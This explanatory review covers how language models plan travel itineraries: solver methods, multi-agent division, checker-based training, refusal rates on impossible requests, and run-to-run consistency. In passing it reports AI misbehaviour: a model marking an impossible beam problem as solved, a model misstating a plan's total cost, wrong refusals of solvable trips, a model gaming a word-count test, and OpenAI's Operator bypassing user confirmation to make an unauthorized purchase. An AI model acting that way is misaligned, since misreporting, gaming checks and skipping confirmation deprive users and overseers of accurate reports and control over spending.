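TravelPlanner suits a solver unusually well because its requests draw on a short, fixed list of constraints, and a designer can prepare the translation of each one in advance. *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents* notes that solver methods rely so heavily on prompts written by experts that the prompts amount to an expert system for the task. The 97% is therefore partly due to the experts who wrote the prompts.

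*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected travel requirements from 1,154 people, who could ask for anything instead of choosing from a list. On these human-written requests, an agent that combined a language model with symbolic search had a constraint satisfaction rate of 37.0%. Shao and colleagues describe this as ten times the rate of purely neural models, which implies a rate of about 4% for those models.

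Translation is harder here because a request for "local dishes" or a "kid-friendly" hotel has no obvious formula. The model has to decide which entry in the database stands for it, and a solver will satisfy a badly chosen entry just as exactly as a good one. The search is larger too, because ChinaTravel, unlike TravelPlanner, checks that each activity follows the last in time and space. A planner therefore needs the travel time between any two places, and the number of pairs grows quickly:

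pairs of places = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

With 500 places, there are 124,750 journeys between pairs of them. The agents also differ, so the gap between 97% and 37.0% does not measure the effect of open-ended requests alone. Still, the gain over neural models is roughly tenfold even on requests that nobody designed for a solver.

### Dividing a trip among several agents

*HiMAP-Travel* keeps the planning in the language model but divides it between a coordinator and a separate agent for each day of the trip. The coordinator gives each day a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested budget. Each agent then plans its day without seeing the searches and reasoning for the other days. The coordinator and the agents use the same model with different instructions.

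The agents share a monitor, an ordinary program that records the money spent, the places booked and the means of transport. When an agent tries to book a restaurant that another day already uses, or to spend more than the remaining budget, the monitor rejects the action and returns the reason. An agent that cannot plan its day reports why and how much money it lacks. The coordinator can then change the assignment, for up to three rounds.

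*HiMAP-Travel* argues that a single agent loses track of the budget as search results pile up. On five-day trips, its single-agent comparison system was within budget on 98% of first days but only 42% of fifth days, while the divided system was within budget on 91% of fifth days. Forgetting may be only part of the reason for the decline. A planner that spends slightly too much every day will usually exceed the total budget near the end of the trip, even if it remembers the limit.

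The divided system had an average final pass rate of 52.65% on TravelPlanner's test requests, compared with 43.98% for the single agent DeepTravel. Both used the same model (Qwen3-8B), training method and search tools. Part of the 8.67-point gain comes from steadier training, because DeepTravel's rate varied widely between training runs and its best run was almost as good as the divided system.

*HiMAP-Travel* also removed one component at a time and tested the rest on the 180 validation requests:

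| System | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 52.8% |
| Without renegotiating assignments | 48.9% |
| Without planning days in parallel | 45.6% |
| Without the monitor | 43.2% |
| Without the coordinator | 39.8% |
| DeepTravel, a single agent | 45.6% |

Without the monitor, the divided system did no better than the single agent. The margin of error on 180 requests is about 7 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The results still suggest dividing a trip helps mainly when a program tracks the shared totals. TravelPlanner's checkers test some of the same rules that the monitor enforces.

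*Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents* reports that other multi-agent systems have outperformed general-purpose agents by anywhere from 2 or 3 percentage points to more than 80. The gain depends on the benchmark's difficulty and on how much human knowledge of the task the designers build in. Systems designed for one benchmark often transfer poorly to another.

### Training on checked plans

The checkers that score plans can also train a model. *HiMAP-Travel* and its version of DeepTravel both use a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several plans for the same request, a program gives each plan a reward, and training makes the better plans more likely:

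advantage of a plan = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

*HiMAP-Travel* compares plans in groups of four. Suppose one plan in a group is feasible and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. Subtracting the average reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the feasible plan an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four plans fail and receive 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. *HiMAP-Travel* reduces this problem by also rewarding plans for meeting individual constraints and subtracting points for overspending.

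It trained on only 45 requests. The comparison with DeepTravel can't show how much this training contributed, because both systems had it.

Training a model to copy correct answers seems to work much less well. Masud and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on the reference answers to 834 BANGLAPLAN problems and tested it on the other 166. Its overall score rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, and its format errors disappeared. But its share of correct plans rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, which is one more plan out of 124. The model had mostly learned to call problems unsolvable, which it did for 90.9% of them. This was easier to learn because all unsolvable problems have the same short answer, while each solvable one has its own plan.

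The reference answers also contained no reasoning, so the model saw finished plans but not how to work them out. A reward from a checker gives credit to any feasible plan, while training on reference answers favors only the plan in the answer key. These results come from one small model and one training recipe, and larger models may learn more from reference answers.

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) applies the checker earlier. Its method, PDDL-INSTRUCT, has the model reason through a plan one action at a time, and an external program checks each step. The model can then learn which action was invalid, not only that the plan failed.

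Training with checkers requires many tasks that a program can score, and *PlanningBench* generates such tasks for both training and testing. It is unclear how far the results carry over to other tasks. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) cites evidence that rewards from checkers can raise scores without making the model's reasoning much stronger. *HiMAP-Travel* used TravelPlanner requests from the same generator, with the same 13 checks, for both training and testing, so a good test score doesn't show how well the model would plan an itinerary with timed entries.

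### Do language models plan at all?

All these remedies bear on an older dispute about whether language models can plan by themselves. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in a position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that they can neither plan nor verify a plan without help. The researchers consider a model a broad but approximate source of knowledge, good for suggesting candidate plans.

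The proposed LLM-Modulo framework puts the model in a loop with external checkers. In the museum example, the model might suggest the museum at 10:00 and the tower at 13:00. A checker would report that this leaves no hour for lunch, and the model would use that feedback to try again. A plan leaves the loop only if it passes every checker, so the user can trust it to meet the constraints that the checkers cover. However, the model may never suggest a plan that passes.

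Much of the evidence came from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on the kinds of problem that planning researchers use. One part has 600 Blocksworld tasks, and a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the names of the objects and actions. The two versions are the same problem to an ordinary planning program, but language models that solved many of the ordinary tasks solved almost none of the disguised ones. This suggested that the models were recalling familiar text about blocks rather than working out a plan.

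Reasoning models weakened this argument. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks. Because o1's score on the ordinary tasks is already close to 100%, they are now of little use for testing newer models.

The strongest reply is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which uses 360 new tasks in eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. These tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings.

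| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, an ordinary planning program | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, had 30 minutes on a single processor core for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro led it by 11 tasks, or 3 percentage points, so the two are about level.

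Recall of these domains from training can't explain most of Gemini's success on the disguised versions. Its reasoning shows that it identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But its total fell by seven in both groups when the domains were disguised, from 104 to 97 in the four it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognized.

A better objection is that some of these domains need little search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which always works. Its biggest leads over Scorpion Maidu were in Childsnack (44 tasks to 23) and Spanner (45 to 30), where plans repeat the same few actions. It fell behind in Sokoban (15 to 22), where one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck. Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length, and they note that planning programs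 keep a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

Models can sometimes find short plans too. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's plans for Blocksworld were close to the shortest possible, even when the problem was disguised. Summaries of its reasoning show it working out which blocks it must move to free the ones it needs.

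Unfamiliar names still lower the feasibility rate. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems and changed nothing else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The extra failures were actions in the wrong form and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. The model may have been losing track of what the new words meant, which is a different weakness from being unable to search.

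*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but only 18% of a set disguised with new vocabulary. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did well on both sets, and typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised puzzle. It seems to use part of that reasoning to learn the new vocabulary.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) says that the planning abilities of language models "remain contested". One claim in the dispute, that models cannot find plans by themselves, no longer fits the strongest reasoning models, but the claim that their plans need an outside check has held up much better. Corrêa and colleagues counted a task as solved only after the validation program had accepted the plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks even with ordinary names.

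Computing power and energy use also matter in choosing between the two kinds of planner. Scorpion Maidu often needs only seconds on one core, while a large language model needs a cluster of specialized chips and far more energy. If the problem is already stated formally, a program like Scorpion Maidu is usually the better choice. A language model is more useful when the traveller makes the request in everyday language, though the result then depends on how accurately the model interprets it.

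## Can a model be relied on to check its plan or to say that none exists?

An infeasible plan does less harm if the model reports the failure, because the traveller can then change the request or plan the trip another way. The best models usually report when no plan can satisfy a request. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the unsolvable tasks in *TREK*, where a refusal counts only if it gives the right cause. The median for the 15 models was 84.3%, whereas the median rate of feasible plans on the solvable tasks was 6.6%.

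Several features of *TREK* make a correct refusal easier. The instructions list the three possible reasons a plan may not exist (something missing from the database, a missing flight or too small a budget). They also tell the model to state which one applies and to look up a place by name before claiming that it doesn't exist. The impossible budgets are well below the lowest possible cost, by at least 8%.

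The unsolvable problems in BANGLAPLAN are often closer to being solvable. Masud and colleagues made them by changing one number or rule in a problem until no plan remained, for example by requiring 187 units when only 186 were available. GPT-6.1 Sol still recognized 255 of the 256 as unsolvable. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B recognized 96.0% of the easy unsolvable problems and 90.3% of the hard ones, a drop of about 6 points, while its share of correct plans fell by 32 points from easy to hard problems.

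This comparison favors refusals, because a plan has to be right in every detail, while "infeasible" is a one-word answer that the model doesn't have to justify in BANGLAPLAN. With thinking off, the same model recognized 54.0% of the easy unsolvable problems and 67.0% of the hard ones, while its share of correct plans fell sharply from the easy problems to the hard ones. A model that answers "infeasible" whenever it fails to find a plan would produce the same pattern, so this model probably did not get better at spotting conflicts as the problems got harder.

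### How much is a refusal worth?

Seven of the eleven configurations that Masud and colleagues tested on BANGLAPLAN scored below the 25.6% that a program would get by calling every problem unsolvable. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking turned off scored above that baseline, but it was wrong about 305 of the 469 problems it called unsolvable.

*TREK* does not list wrong refusals separately, but its other figures allow an estimate. GPT-5.6 misjudged whether a plan exists on 4.4% of all 800 tasks, or about 35. Eight of these tasks were unsolvable, so it refused or submitted no plan on about 27 of the 533 solvable ones (5.1%). Nearly all of the 27 must have been trips to several cities, because a refusal books no city and GPT-5.6 missed the city on only 0.4% of single-city trips.

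How far a user should trust a refusal depends on how common unsolvable requests are:

share of refusals that are right = (u × f) ÷ (u × f + (1 − u) × w)

Here u is the share of requests that are unsolvable, f is the share of unsolvable requests that the model refuses, and w is the share of solvable requests that it refuses. Suppose GPT-5.6 received 1,000 requests, 50 of them unsolvable. At its *TREK* rates, it would refuse about 48 of the 50 unsolvable requests and about 48 of the 950 solvable ones, so about half of its refusals would be wrong.

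| Model and benchmark | Refusals that are right, on the benchmark | If 5% of requests are unsolvable | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, BANGLAPLAN | 98% | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking, BANGLAPLAN | 94% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6, *TREK* | 91% | 50% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking, BANGLAPLAN | 35% | 8% | 2% |

Benchmark designers choose the share of unsolvable requests. It is a third in *TREK* and about a quarter in BANGLAPLAN. Masud and colleagues report that it is 15% in *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on booking tickets for games. If real users make impossible requests less often, a larger share of a model's refusals will be wrong in use than on the benchmark.

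A wrong refusal is also harder to catch than a wrong plan. A reader can check a plan against the constraints one at a time, but confirming that no plan exists requires ruling out every alternative. For the visitor who has to reach the station by 16:15, that means checking all four combinations of visits and then the taxi. A refusal that names a missing flight or hotel is much easier to check.

### Models that almost never refuse

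Some models have the opposite bias. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four older models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o, 50 planning tasks in ordinary language. Ten tasks were unsolvable, and the instructions explained how to say so.

The models recognized an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. At least 13 of the 32 came from one task, in which a robot has no gripper that can pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, they wrongly claimed only once that no plan existed. When these models say that no plan exists, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the task is impossible, but getting a plan from them is hardly any evidence that the task can be solved.

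Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which the reasoning model o1-preview recognized 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. The much higher rates in *TREK* and BANGLAPLAN come from newer models on different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models.

### Impossible requests marked as solved

A model can also detect that a request is impossible and answer it anyway. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems with a known physical limit, such as the load at which a steel beam collapses. Half of the designs in the main test exceeded the limit. The models had to label each reply either "solved" or "cannot solve".

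Claude Opus 5 calculated the limits precisely when Yang and Wang asked for nothing else, but it rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams. In one reply, about a beam loaded 30% above its collapse load, it stated that the load was too high, but still gave all the requested values and marked the problem as solved. The answer format may have encouraged this, because it allowed only one status for all four requested values, and three of them were still valid for an overloaded beam.

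Yang and Wang then asked some models only whether the load or speed was possible. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design they received and accepted every possible one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had already rejected every impossible design, and no possible ones, in the main test, where they gave full answers.

Someone planning a trip could likewise ask whether any plan can meet the constraints before asking for an itinerary. The gain may be smaller for trips, because judging whether one is feasible can require a search through many combinations, rather than the single calculation needed for a beam.

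Telling a model to watch for impossible requests can make it solve fewer valid ones. In an earlier paper, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, offering them the label "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

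### Which constraint do models give up?

A model that answers an impossible request has to break at least one constraint. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts in the writing tests, such as one for a text that avoids the letter "e" but contains the word "telephone". When required words conflicted with a banned letter in this way, models included the words 73–100% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. When one constraint demanded digits and another forbade them, models usually left the digits out. Vasileva also placed the conflict between required words and a banned letter among two to six other constraints, and models still broke the letter ban.

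Most of the impossible prompts contain many constraints that cannot all be met at once. On these, models tended to meet simple constraints, such as avoiding a particular word, and to miss those that require exact counts. This may not reflect a preference, because exact counts are also the constraints they miss most often on solvable prompts. Some of the direct contradictions appear in only three prompts, so their rates are uncertain.

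The tests measured which constraints the model met, but not whether it mentioned the conflict, which a traveller needs to know about. If a model treats named places the way it treats required words, it might answer the request with the 16:15 deadline by offering a plan that includes the museum, the tower and lunch but arrives at 16:30. The plan would look complete, but the traveller would miss the train.

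### Can models find errors in plans?

GPT-6.1 Sol failed to recognize only one of the unsolvable BANGLAPLAN problems, which had a budget of 61,799 taka. The model's plan cost 61,800 taka, one more than the budget, but the model reported a total of 60,300. A user could find the mistake by adding up the prices, but one who trusts the stated total has no reason to check.

A model can still make such slips when it checks its work step by step. For one of Vasileva's prompts, a model must write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted the sentences, counted the words and corrected the errors it found, but in its final answer two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guarantees matching counts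 without any counting.

A second model call may not help if it has the same information as the first. In one experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents carried out tasks one action at a time, and any forbidden action ended the attempt. In one version, the same model also acted as a critic and reviewed each action in advance. Forbidden actions ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's rejections used up steps, so 15.0% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it. The critic never led an agent to recognize that a task was unsolvable.

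The critic read the same history as the agent and could not check the current situation, so it could easily share the agent's mistaken beliefs. The agents could check the situation but did so before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure.

Models may check plans better against an explicit list of constraints. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) has the model compare each route with a structured list, and 95.38% of 800 routes were valid. Without such a list, the model can only follow a general instruction to check the solution. However, the check will not catch a plan that breaks a constraint missing from the list.

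Users could also use a model's stated confidence to decide which plans to check. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish two properties that this confidence needs, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that the model succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates if it is higher for successes than for failures. A model that solves 35% of its tasks and always states 35% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which plans to check.

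Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measure of reliability combines consistency, predictability, and robustness to changes in the task.

### What happens when the same task runs again?

A feasibility rate of 35%, averaged over several runs, can mean that a model always solves the same 35% of the tasks or that it solves every task about a third of the time. In the first case, rerunning a failed task is pointless. In the second, solving a task once is little evidence that the model will solve it on the next run.

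*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure that distinguishes the two cases, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is:

all-runs rate = ways to choose k of the c successes ÷ ways to choose k of the n runs

If three of four runs succeed and k is 2, the estimate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

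CAR-bench, which tests assistants for drivers, uses this measure with three runs per task. As *TRACE* (2026) describes it, the assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules. *Policy as Code* (2026) compares its own entry with the runner-up on 30 tasks:

| | *Policy as Code* | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 57 of 90 | 57 of 90 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Tasks solved all three times | 60.0% | 50.0% |

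The two systems have the same average, so a user with only one attempt has the same chance of success with either. A user who can test each result and try again would do better with the runner-up, but a task that has worked once is more likely to work again with *Policy as Code*.

A model may also admit that a task is impossible in one run but not in another. Some CAR-bench tasks remove a tool or a piece of information that the assistant needs, and the assistant has to say what is missing rather than invent a result. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, with an added checking system, attempted ten such tasks three times each. It succeeded in 90% of the runs and at least once on every task, but it succeeded all three times on only seven tasks.

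Consistency varies widely between tests. In *Ticket-Bench*, GPT-5 solved 91% of tasks in all three runs. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) has more complicated dependencies between the parts of a task. There, DeepSeek V3.2 solved more tasks at least once in four runs than any other model, but it solved only 12% of them all four times.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared six models' behavior when they repeated 19 tasks, including scheduling tasks, with 1,140 runs in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. An agent planning a trip might search for hotels every time but enter a different price limit.

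A traveller can use this variation as a simple warning. If three runs disagree about whether a trip fits the budget, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because Vasileva's repeated attempts tended to fail on the same prompts.

### What can a traveller check?

Many constraints are cheap to check before the trip, but some errors show only when someone follows the plan.

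| Constraint | How to check it | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Add up the prices on the booking sites | before paying |
| Opening hours and entry times | Look at the operator's website | before paying |
| Travel time | Enter each leg in a mapping service with its departure time | before leaving |
| Needs of the travellers | Ask the hotel or attraction | sometimes only on arrival |
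| Delays and queues | Allow spare time and check again on the day | during the trip |

*Using AI to plan your trip?*, a Newsweek article (Ullman, 2026), describes how Michelle Jensen, who owns a travel company, planned two weeks in Hawaii after storms limited some attractions to certain days. She looked up the opening days on each attraction's website, gave them to Claude and asked it to build the itinerary. This protected the plan from outdated opening hours, but Claude could still have built a bad itinerary from correct facts. Jensen also checked the itinerary, and said the method still saved her time.

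Ullman also gives an example of a plan that looks reasonable until someone maps it. The traveller leaves a hotel in St. George, Utah, at 8:00 for a 9:00 hike at the Temple of Sinawava in Zion National Park, but the drive to the visitor centre alone takes an hour. During the shuttle season, the road beyond it is closed to private cars, so the traveller must then park, wait for a shuttle and ride to the start of the hike. A checker that used only the driving time to the park would accept this plan.

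Unstated needs are harder to check because the traveller may not think of them until something goes wrong. If they are stated, the traveller can check the itinerary against them. Ullman suggests giving the model the children's ages, a hotel nap from 13:00 to 15:00 and a 20-minute limit on any walk.

Finding an error can be much easier than fixing it, because changing one booking may force changes to others, and the traveller then has to check the new plan.

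### Agents that make the bookings

Mistakes cost more when an agent can spend money. According to Ullman, Google's Gemini can suggest flights and hotels through its connections to Google's travel services but cannot book them. The traveller can therefore check the price and cancellation terms before paying. A confirmation step inside the agent gives the traveller the same opportunity only if the agent cannot skip it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorized purchase.

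Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a separate program block invalid actions, rather than letting the model decide whether to check. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* similarly recommends turning more of the assistant's rules into code, because the language model that checks the remaining rules is sometimes wrong.

When constraints interact, the program has to check all the bookings together before the agent pays for anything it cannot cancel. If the program checked each booking separately, the agent could buy the 10:00 museum ticket without breaking any rule, even though that ticket leaves no feasible plan for the day.
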